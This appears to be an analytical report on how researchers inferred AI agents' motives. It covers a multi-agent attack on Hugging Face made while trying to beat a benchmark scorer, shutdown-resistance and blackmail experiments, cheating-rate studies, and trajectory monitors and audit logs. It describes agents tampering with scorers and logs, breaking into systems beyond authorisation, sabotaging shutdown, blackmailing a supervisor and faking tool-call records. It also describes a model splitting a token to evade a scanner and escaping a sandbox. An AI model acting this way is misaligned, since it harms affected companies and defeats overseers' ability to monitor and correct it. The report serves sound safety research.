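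On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 7,677 of them on 11 July, the day the attack peaked on the board. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length from the timeline's summary, where Hugging Face reaches the same conclusion as OpenAI, but more cautiously. As far as it could infer, the agent was trying to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks itself. The only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

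The five datasets are good evidence that the attack was related to the test, but weaker evidence of how the agents meant to use them. A record of another agent's run may contain both a solution to copy and information about how the scorer judged that run, and the download looks the same in Hugging Face's logs whichever one the agents were after.

Hugging Face also had only part of the agents' history. It reconstructed the timeline from its own systems and an outside server that the agents had taken over as a base. The message board, where the agents discussed what they knew and what they still needed, was on OpenAI's systems. Nobody could determine from Hugging Face's logs alone what share of the agents' effort had gone into the attack, or what they had worked on before it.

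### What the agents were after

According to Greenblatt, agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags within four hours of the board starting, which gave them the right flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the benchmark's published version checks both the flag and the method, but OpenAI's internal version checked only the flag. The agents' belief was therefore reasonable but wrong, and they could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already knew how to produce.

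Instead, they spent days looking for a way past a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the target programs with versions they could break into in the approved way. Others tried to alter the record of their actions or interfere with the scoring. Wijk and colleagues believe this work accounted for most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

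The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn from them how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents than finding solutions, partly because many of them were already confident that their tasks had none. On this account, the agents wanted to understand the scorer so that they could disguise how they had got their flags and pass.

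The explanation depends on the agents' mistaken belief that the attack could improve their scores. The way OpenAI's scorer worked made this impossible. A reviewer who knew that, and assumed the agents did too, would have had to conclude that they weren't attacking for the score.

### Why the means took up most of the activity

Each message adds one to a count whatever its purpose, so the activity that takes the most work dominates the total. An agent that needs a password to read a single file, and has a 1% chance of guessing it on each try, will make 100 guesses on average and then read the file once. About 99% of its actions are guesses, although it needs the password only to read the file. If somebody gave it the password, it would pursue the same goal without guessing.

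An easy step takes few messages, even if it is important. Within six hours of the first message, the agents had learned to produce the flags, which was the closest they came to beating the test. By the six-hour mark they had posted 1,953 messages, about 3% of the more than 60,000 they would post by the end of 13 July, not counting files. Breaking into a company took far more communication, because the agents had to pass on credentials, compare failed attempts and divide up the work.

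The last step can be missing from an activity log. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them. If so, the agents probably never submitted an answer, and a log of their activity would contain a lot of preparation but no attempt to collect the score.

The most common activity also changed from day to day, so the apparent goal depends on which period someone counts.

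| Period | What took up the most activity | Goal that someone might infer |
|---|---|---|
| First hours of the board | Working together on valid solutions | To solve the tasks |
| 10 July | Tricking the scorer, including by altering logs | To corrupt the test |
| Afternoon of 11 July | Attacking Hugging Face | To get into Hugging Face |
| 13 July, hacking only | Attacking OpenAI's software repository | To take over OpenAI's systems |

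The agents' assigned tasks never changed, and wanting to pass them would explain all four rows of the table. The table doesn't prove that this was their goal, because they might have picked up new goals. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four problems behind the incident, and quotes an agent that noticed the group had drifted from the original task.

The choice of what to count also matters. The agents split large files into fragments and posted each fragment as a separate entry, so 87% of the board's 1.2 million entries are fragments of fewer than 6,000 files. Someone who counted entries would conclude that the agents did little except send each other files.

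Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. At the peak of the attack, about 90% of the messages rated highly important concerned Hugging Face, compared with about 60% of all messages. The ratings are a better measure than message counts of what moved the agents to act, but they don't explain why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face. A message such as "we can now read their files" can redirect hundreds of readers without mentioning the scorer, if they already hope to learn about it. The post rated most important came two days before the attack and contained code for replacing target programs.

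The 90% participation rate is much weaker evidence of a shared desire to attack Hugging Face than it would be if the nearly 500 agents that joined had decided independently. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and read the same board, and many joined whichever team was active without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. The rate also counts an agent that helped briefly the same as one that led the attack. And it covers only agents that had found the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The others may never have had the chance to join, so the rate can't be applied to them.

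### The evidence that put the steps in order

The order of events is the simplest evidence against the first accounts. The agents could produce flags by the early hours of 9 July but first gained access to Hugging Face's private files on 11 July. Agents that wanted only the flags would have had no reason to continue. But these agents might still have wanted complete solutions, since a strict scorer would accept a working method of breaking in through the specified flaw but not a flag alone.

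The agents' treatment of the flags reveals more about their goal. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by illegitimate means, because they expected the scorer to search its transcript for the flag's first appearance. Some warned new arrivals not to look at their own flags. An agent that only wanted the answer would have no reason to avoid seeing it, which suggests that these agents wanted to look honest to the scorer.

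Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to learn more about the scorer. They set up programs that would report to the board on how the scoring ran. The reports would come after these agents' own runs had ended, so the agents could not use the results themselves. Their behavior makes much more sense as research into the scorer for the group than as an attempt to obtain answers.

The assignments that agents gave each other connect this research to the attack. One agent took over as a coordinator on 9 July and sent hundreds of assignments, mostly about making cheats look legitimate. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that began with one of its assignments. Once the attack was under way, the coordinator asked other agents to search Hugging Face's network for a link to the servers that ran the test's target programs, which it hoped to replace. They found none, and the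 coordinator seemed to lose interest. This would make sense if access to Hugging Face was useful to it only as a route to those servers. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

This agent wasn't one of the attack's leaders, and an agent that did become a leader had a vaguer reason for taking part. It thought that earlier agents' logs for its own task might contain new ideas even if all those agents had failed, and that it had enough budget left to help others. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would serve their purposes and just hoped to find something interesting.

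To compare motives more systematically, AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
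| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two figures are too close to show which motive mattered more. When the analysts picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. That supports the investigators' conclusion, but not overwhelmingly. An agent might have wanted the records for information about the scorer, so the two categories overlap, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

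The July accounts were therefore more incomplete than false. Some agents probably wanted solutions. In August, OpenAI still said that looking up solutions online was a primary driver of the incident, but it also described agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. Both can be true if different agents had different reasons, or if "solution" includes anything that would help an agent pass.

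The transcripts also help show what the agents knew. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents may not even have considered the work cheating. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts check between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found strong evidence that agents often recognised the behaviour as unintended. They found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent that believed it had permission could have sent the same commands, so counting commands would not show what the agent believed.

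It is less clear whether passing the test was the final goal. Some agents gave up what they believed was their last chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, although several of them thought they were poisoned and had little to lose. Training may also explain some of the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting round technical restrictions, and that the model had in rare cases learned to communicate with other agents through improvised channels. An agent with these habits might probe servers and help its peers even when neither helped it pass.

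### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could read only a small part themselves and relied on AI analysts for the rest. Most of these analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The investigators' final set of records was fairly complete. They picked 100 random messages from the board and had an analyst look for the agent behind each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, so missing transcripts are unlikely to have changed the overall findings. Missing transcripts were a greater risk for the investigators' earlier drafts, which relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI later found to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity.

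Errors in the analysis are a bigger worry. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The 60% figure depends on an AI model that sorted messages by project. The investigators had to merge two of its categories, attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to alter logs, because the model was so unreliable at telling them apart.

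The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. This bias matters for the table of motives because an analyst that adopts the agent's viewpoint may accept the agent's own explanation of its actions.

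Agents created false tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently all in small tests, so a log is not always reliable evidence even of what an agent did.

OpenAI had blocked access to the research model behind most of the attack, even for its own researchers. The investigators therefore couldn't run the most direct experiment, which would be to give new agents the same tasks and tell them that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, this would strongly support the investigators' account. If they attacked anyway, some other motive must have been involved.

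Outside critics mostly object to the investigation's scope. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. But agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Some critics add that relying on GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst would fail badly if the models were colluding.

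Others dispute that the investigation was independent, since OpenAI could redact non-public information and can decide whom to invite next time. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their findings.

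The narrow scope is probably a bigger obstacle to judging the agents' goal than the redactions are. An account of a goal should help predict what agents do in other situations, but this one rests almost entirely on one week of one benchmark. The later attack on OpenAI's own systems would be a useful check, although agents running on a different model carried out part of it.

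## How a rate of bad acts is mistaken for a motive: shutdown resistance

The Hugging Face investigators could not test their account of the motive by rerunning the agents under new conditions. Researchers have been able to do this with a simpler behaviour that caused alarm in 2025, when some models disabled a script that was about to shut down the computer they were using. At first, almost the only evidence was how often this happened, and many people concluded that the models wanted to survive. Further experiments with the same setup point to a different motive, though researchers disagree about how reassuring it is.

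### The maths quiz

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting another problem would shut down the machine. It could make the request and lose the chance to finish, or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. In early tests that didn't instruct the models to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

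Much of the press coverage treated the shutdown resistance as self-preservation, but Palisade considered a survival drive only one of several hypotheses. When it asked models to explain their actions, the answer was often that they had needed to finish the task.

The 79% rate doesn't favour either explanation. Disabling the script helps a model keep running, whether that is its goal or only a means of solving the remaining problems. If both explanations predict sabotage in about 80% of runs, the likelihood ratio is 1, and another 10,000 runs of the same test wouldn't change it.

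Palisade learned more by varying the prompt, but the results differed between models. When the prompt included the words "allow yourself to be shut down", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script in some runs. One of them, codex-mini, did so 47% of the time even when also instructed to allow the shutdown with the task unfinished.

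Another version warned the models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model Palisade tested this way, as one would expect if they had a survival drive. But the warning made the scenario less realistic, and Palisade thought the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

An independent experimenter used Palisade's code to test another explanation, that reasoning models may behave as if a grader were always watching because they are trained on automatically graded tasks. The experimenter's prompt therefore told the model that it would earn points for the user's task until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for letting the shutdown happen. Under this prompt, adding the warning that the model would never run again made no appreciable difference. The experimenter had tuned the prompt on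 two of the models, so those two models' results count for less.

### Changing the instructions and the timing

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar quiz for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could read. Gemini had to collect all the problems before it could submit its answers. Its third request triggered a warning that the next request would shut down the machine, so obeying meant never submitting anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's next action was to request another problem. They ran each version 1,000 times.

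| Version of the quiz | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Prompt gives shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, which comes only after Gemini submits its answers | 100% |

In many of the 93% of runs outside the top row's 7%, Gemini didn't sabotage the shutdown but tried to save its results or submit its answers early, which a conscientious employee might also do. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two teams' rates aren't comparable.

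Gemini's reasoning suggested why it hesitated. When it disobeyed the instruction to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without the instruction and 89% of those with it, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown was a trick and that dealing with it was the real challenge.

With the instruction, the share of all runs in which Gemini suspected a trick and didn't comply fell from about 31% to 14%. The share in which it didn't comply and had no such suspicion fell from about 62% to 2%. So the instruction nearly eliminated noncompliance except when Gemini thought the shutdown might be part of a puzzle. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample of its classifications.

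The prompt that brought compliance to 100% also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the warning, because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. A tally would have counted these attempts to obey as resistance.

With the same clarified prompts, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which is still far below o3's 79%.

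The most useful of these tests for a survival drive moves the shutdown to after the task. A model with a survival drive has as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before, while a model whose goal is to finish the quiz has no reason to resist once it has finished. All three models complied every time, even though this version had none of the clarified instructions, which is strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in these models. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that the models might still have a weak preference for staying on that their tendency to follow instructions overrides. They also warn that resistance could return in a modified version of the quiz.

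### What persisted in the larger study

Palisade's much larger follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Its results were less clear-cut. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's prompt reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told clearly that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took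 priority over "literally any other instruction".

Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation for o3 and GPT-5, whose resistance nearly vanished after one plain instruction. It is harder to believe of Grok 4, which still resisted in two runs out of three after a clarified instruction that would leave a person in little doubt about what to do. On the other hand, a strong survival drive should not give way to one more sentence about priorities. Wording clearly matters a great deal. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own quiz, those prompts also worked less well than the ones DeepMind had written.

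Schlatter and colleagues also found that moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt consistently made models less obedient, which neither explanation predicts. An application's developer writes the system prompt, and OpenAI trains its models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, so the move should have made models more obedient. A survival drive doesn't explain the result, because the threat to the model is the same wherever the instruction appears. In Palisade's earlier tests, models often said they had ignored the user's instruction in favour of the developer's, but that can't fully explain their resistance if they resisted even more when the instruction came from the developer.

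Thorstad gives four reasons why these results are weak evidence that future AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. Nothing serious was at stake in the quiz, it was a single task, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, and DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the models it tested. The point about Grok 4 is only partly convincing, because it applies only to runs in which the user's prompt told the model to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and real users will often forget to mention shutdown.

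### Is finishing the task a reassuring motive?

In the online replies to DeepMind's findings, nearly everyone accepted that the models were mostly trying to complete the quiz, but people disagreed about whether that makes the behaviour less worrying.

One of the DeepMind researchers argued that the model resisted shutdown because it had adopted the goal in its prompt and reasoned that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal. This is very different from a drive to survive that the model carries into every task. If models take their goals from their instructions, developers can add a rule that overrides those goals, such as never doing anything that a fully informed developer would disapprove of. The researcher was much more frightened by the idea of a model with long-term goals of its own, which no prompt could override.

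A critic replied that reasoning from the current task to avoiding shutdown is exactly what people have feared for decades. Staying on helps with almost any task, as do money, access and freedom from interference. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue the same instrumental ones. A model can resist shutdown without a lasting survival drive, because it can work out in each session that being shut down would stop it from finishing. On this view, the clarified prompt showed only that explicit instructions influence today's models more than the advantages of staying on do. Forbidding one such behaviour might leave the model free to do something else its user would hate, such as reporting the user to the government.

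More runs of the original quiz can't settle this, since both sides expect resistance when priorities are unclear and compliance when they are clear. They disagree about how broadly a general rule would work. If the DeepMind researcher is right, one well-written rule should prevent many kinds of bad behaviour, including kinds it doesn't mention. The critic expects such a rule to work mainly on the behaviour it mentions, and expects instructions to become less effective as developers train models on longer tasks.

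The critic also predicted that telling models to obey the user's intent would not stop them from resisting shutdown in Palisade's quiz. The DeepMind researcher agreed, but for a different reason, arguing that the situation is too odd for a model to tell what the user intends. A fair test would therefore need a situation where the user's wishes are obvious.

A study of cheating comes closer to such a test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Telling them to solve the tasks legitimately did not stop the cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure.

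The critic would expect that shift, although the large overall drop shows that instructions still strongly affect behavior. A model that cared only about passing would also have reason to heed a warning about automatic failure, so the drop has more than one possible explanation. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so some of those increases could be due to chance.

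Both sides of the dispute also assume that models misbehave because of what they expect to achieve. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Propensity Inference*, an AISI study. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, including one where an AI assistant could hide a message advising the company to discontinue the assistant. They varied 12 features of these settings, including whether the bad act would succeed.

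Whether the act would succeed made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the salient parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions. If so, we may learn less about instrumental reasoning from the quiz than either side supposes. But the researchers don't know whether the models noticed that the act would fail, because the settings often made this less obvious than the threats and conflicts.

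Goals had a more consistent effect than threats to the AI. When giving the model a goal, or making that goal conflict with the humans' goals, made a large difference, bad behaviour increased in 92% of cases. This pattern is more consistent with pursuing an assigned goal than with mainly trying to survive.

More capable models were also more sensitive to conflicts over goals, but some of the largest effects may not support the critic's forecast. These came from Claude 4.5 models in a setting where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Not sending the email counted as a bad act. In the transcripts, the models often held back to ask the user for clarification, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may be entirely benign.

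### The blackmail test

Besides the maths quiz, the evidence for self-preservation includes a test that Thorstad recounts. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Removing the conflict over goals did not stop the behaviour here, though it did in the quiz. Anthropic tested models from several companies, and most still resorted to blackmail without any assigned goal, even when the emails said that the replacement model would have the same priorities. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the replacement shared their priorities, or reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for the company. Anthropic's researchers thought the cause was probably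 a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

This is better evidence of a survival drive than the quiz, because there was no unfinished task to explain the behaviour. Its own weakness is that the emails gave the model a threat, an obvious way to remove it, and few other options. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that people might be able to manipulate a model into almost any behaviour by designing a scenario to produce it. They suggest checking whether the behaviour becomes less common when nothing threatens the model.

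### What a rate can forecast

A rate can be useful without revealing a motive. In Gray Swan's test of cheating on ordinary tasks, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that gave each of these two models 1,000 similar tasks should expect cheating in about eight runs from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 630 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is a good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra for such work, whatever makes Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat.

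The rate combines several kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash is more dishonest. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion could have been careless, whereas tampering with a scorer is harder to do by accident.

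Small differences between rates may be chance. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI found cheating in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4, 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% by GPT-5.5, with 475 runs each. Even if the runs were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so repeating the test could easily change the order of the three models. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

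The bigger difficulty is deciding which conditions count as similar. In Järviniemi and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved badly in 22% of all its runs, but in 89% of runs in one email-assistant scenario and in none of the 1,448 runs in another. The overall rate would poorly predict the model's behavior in either scenario.

Other agents can change the rate too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When given a new problem with no record of other agents' work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A company that tests agents one at a time and then deploys them as a team could therefore badly misjudge how often they will cheat.

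Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them and severe overstatement of success in around 2%, though some sessions may have had both. For a company whose developers use similar agents in similar ways, these figures are a better guide than rates from scenarios that researchers adjusted until models misbehaved.

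Forecasts are least reliable when the stakes change. Cawley (2026) makes such a forecast from Gray Swan's results in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It has some support. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results, mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But that study is about the effects of learning to cheat during training, and it doesn't show that a model with a higher score on Gray Swan's test will do more harm when more is at stake.

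A low rate can mislead in the same way. In Palisade's early tests, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet never resisted shutdown, whether or not they were told to allow it. Someone who took this as proof that the models didn't object to being shut down would not have expected the blackmail.

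## How review of whole trajectories works and where it fails

A test that produces a rate covers only the situations its designers thought of. In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it paused access after the model misbehaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, because checking one action at a time no longer showed what the model was working towards over a long run.

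### From single steps to whole runs

Many safeguards block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve a sensitive one. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model working on a problem noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and had its program join them while running, so the token never appeared in one piece.

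A scanner that looks for complete tokens will not stop either half. Someone who reads the run in order can see from the arguments of the calls that the halves fit together, and that the later request works only because the program has joined them. They can also see that the model split the token just after receiving the scanner's rejection of the whole one, which makes a harmless reason very unlikely. In this case the model also stated, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner.

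Some rules concern the order of actions. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that no outside network call may follow access to a certain class of data unless a sanitising step comes in between. The same call can be allowed in one run and forbidden in another, so checking the call alone can't enforce the rule.

An action can also look less sinister when the reviewer knows what the agent had read beforehand. OpenAI ran the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The contest's instructions said to submit results publicly on GitHub. To do that, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point. A reviewer who saw only the upload might suspect that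 the model was leaking company research. The contest's instructions suggest that it was trying to submit its results as they directed, though that doesn't excuse breaking out of the sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method.

The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gives no figures for either claim, or for how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. The result is encouraging, but the replays didn't always reproduce the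 original misbehaviour, which makes it harder to tell how much the safeguards helped.

In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, had the command not timed out. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began logging in to other machines, including failed attempts on some that belonged to other employees. Neither did much damage, but a reviewer trying to identify the model's goal would want to see the unexplained login attempts.

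### Tracing one action back through the log

A reviewer often starts from one suspicious action and wants to know where it came from. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automates this search. The method takes the action, the log up to that action and a question in plain language. It returns the source (the step where the relevant basis for the action first took effect) and the later steps that carried this basis forward.

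Suppose an airline's customer-service agent cancels a booking by calling a tool with the reservation number. A clause in the agent's instructions justified the call, but the number came from the user's message. A single tool call combines several decisions, and these can have different sources. The clause doesn't contain the number and applies to any booking that meets its conditions. The number would be the same if the customer had asked for a different seat instead. A method that ranks steps by their overall importance to the call would mix the two sources together.

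Many companies offer their models only as an online service, so the method never consults the model that acted. Instead, a small open model with 2 or 3 billion parameters analyses the log:

1. A template turns the question into an alternative action without the part being asked about, such as going ahead without committing to that reservation number.
2. The small model reads the log, followed by a choice between the real action and the alternative. *J* measures how strongly it favours the real one, averaged over both ways of labelling the options A and B.
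3. For each token *i* in the log, the method calculates how sensitive *J* is to a small change in *eᵢ*, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
4. It gives more weight to tokens that resemble the words of the question.
5. It adds up the token scores within each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't win on length alone.

The score of a token is

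‖∂*J*/∂*eᵢ*‖₁ · exp(*Rᵢ*/τ)

where the first factor adds up the absolute sensitivities, *Rᵢ* is the token's similarity to the question, and τ sets how much that similarity counts.

Three small models each rank the steps in this way. If they agree on the top step, it becomes the source. If they disagree, a slightly larger model chooses from the steps that at least one of them placed in its top three. The method then adds at most four steps between the source and the action, picking those with the best combined ranks.

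Liu and colleagues used 1,041 of their 1,396 test questions about simulated runs for the main comparison. Their method found the right source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the larger models they asked to read the log and answer directly. Their method took 7.4 seconds per question on one graphics processor, while the commercial models took 10.5 to 36.9 seconds over the internet. None of those models is among the strongest available now, so the lead in accuracy may not last. Both the new method and Sonnet recovered the exact set of intermediate steps only about 30% of the time.

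The overall accuracy also hides large differences between kinds of question.

| Question about the action | Source found by the new method | Source found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

On policy questions, Sonnet often picked a general description of what the agent could do instead of the clause that applied. On questions about values, the new method tended to pick a later mention of the right value instead of its source. In one run, an agent read the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history at step 12, used it to update an order at step 17, and later put it into a change of address. The method identified step 17 as the source instead of step 12. Nearly three-quarters of its errors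 on such questions were of this kind, because the score measures relevance and ignores which mention came first.

Whether an action was innocent can depend on where the information it used first appeared. If an agent copies a password from a file it shouldn't have opened and then uses it in a routine command, a trace that starts at the command leaves out the theft. A plain text search for the ZIP code would have found step 12, but a search for the complete token would have failed on OpenAI's model, which never wrote the token in one piece.

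The method's rankings depend on the question, not just on what stands out in the log. Liu and colleagues changed only the question and kept the run and the action the same. They scored each ranking as 1 divided by the position of the correct step, so a perfect method would average 1. The average was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one, and 0.36 with a question about a different aspect of the action. When they rescored the last set of rankings against the correct answers to the new questions, the average rose to 0.70.

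Even people can disagree about where an action came from, and some actions have no single origin for an auditor to find. GPT-5.6 drafted the reference answers, and human reviewers checked them. The reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 answers because another source was also plausible. Excluding those answers didn't change which method came first overall.

Liu and colleagues point out that a correct trace also doesn't show what caused the action inside the model. In one of their experiments, on runs by the model Qwen3.5-9B, two Granite models were much worse than Qwen at reproducing its actions but better at finding the sources of those actions. The method therefore seems to pick out text that would justify the action to a reader, which may not be the text that caused the agent to act. An agent that cancelled the booking only to end the conversation sooner would get the same policy trace if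 its log were the same.

### What the log has to contain

Any such tracing needs a log with the right contents. Nian and colleagues define auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The goal is accountability, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and who or what was responsible for a violation. They argue that accountability is impossible unless the system is auditable, and they set five requirements.

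| Requirement | What the auditor needs to know | Example of a log that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It has the tool's name but not the arguments |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | It leaves out retries, fallbacks and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Whether the record can settle compliance | It has no field for the user's consent |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the agent that called a service but not the one that delegated the task |
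| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Someone can change old entries unnoticed |

None of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues compare meets all five, and they find lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity the most neglected. Gaps in coverage make logs ambiguous. If a log contains no approval, nobody may have given one, or the software may not have recorded it. Explicit entries for the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, though Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem. Until it is solved, a check against a rule should have three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record doesn't show which. A reviewer who counts the third result as a violation may report misconduct that never happened.

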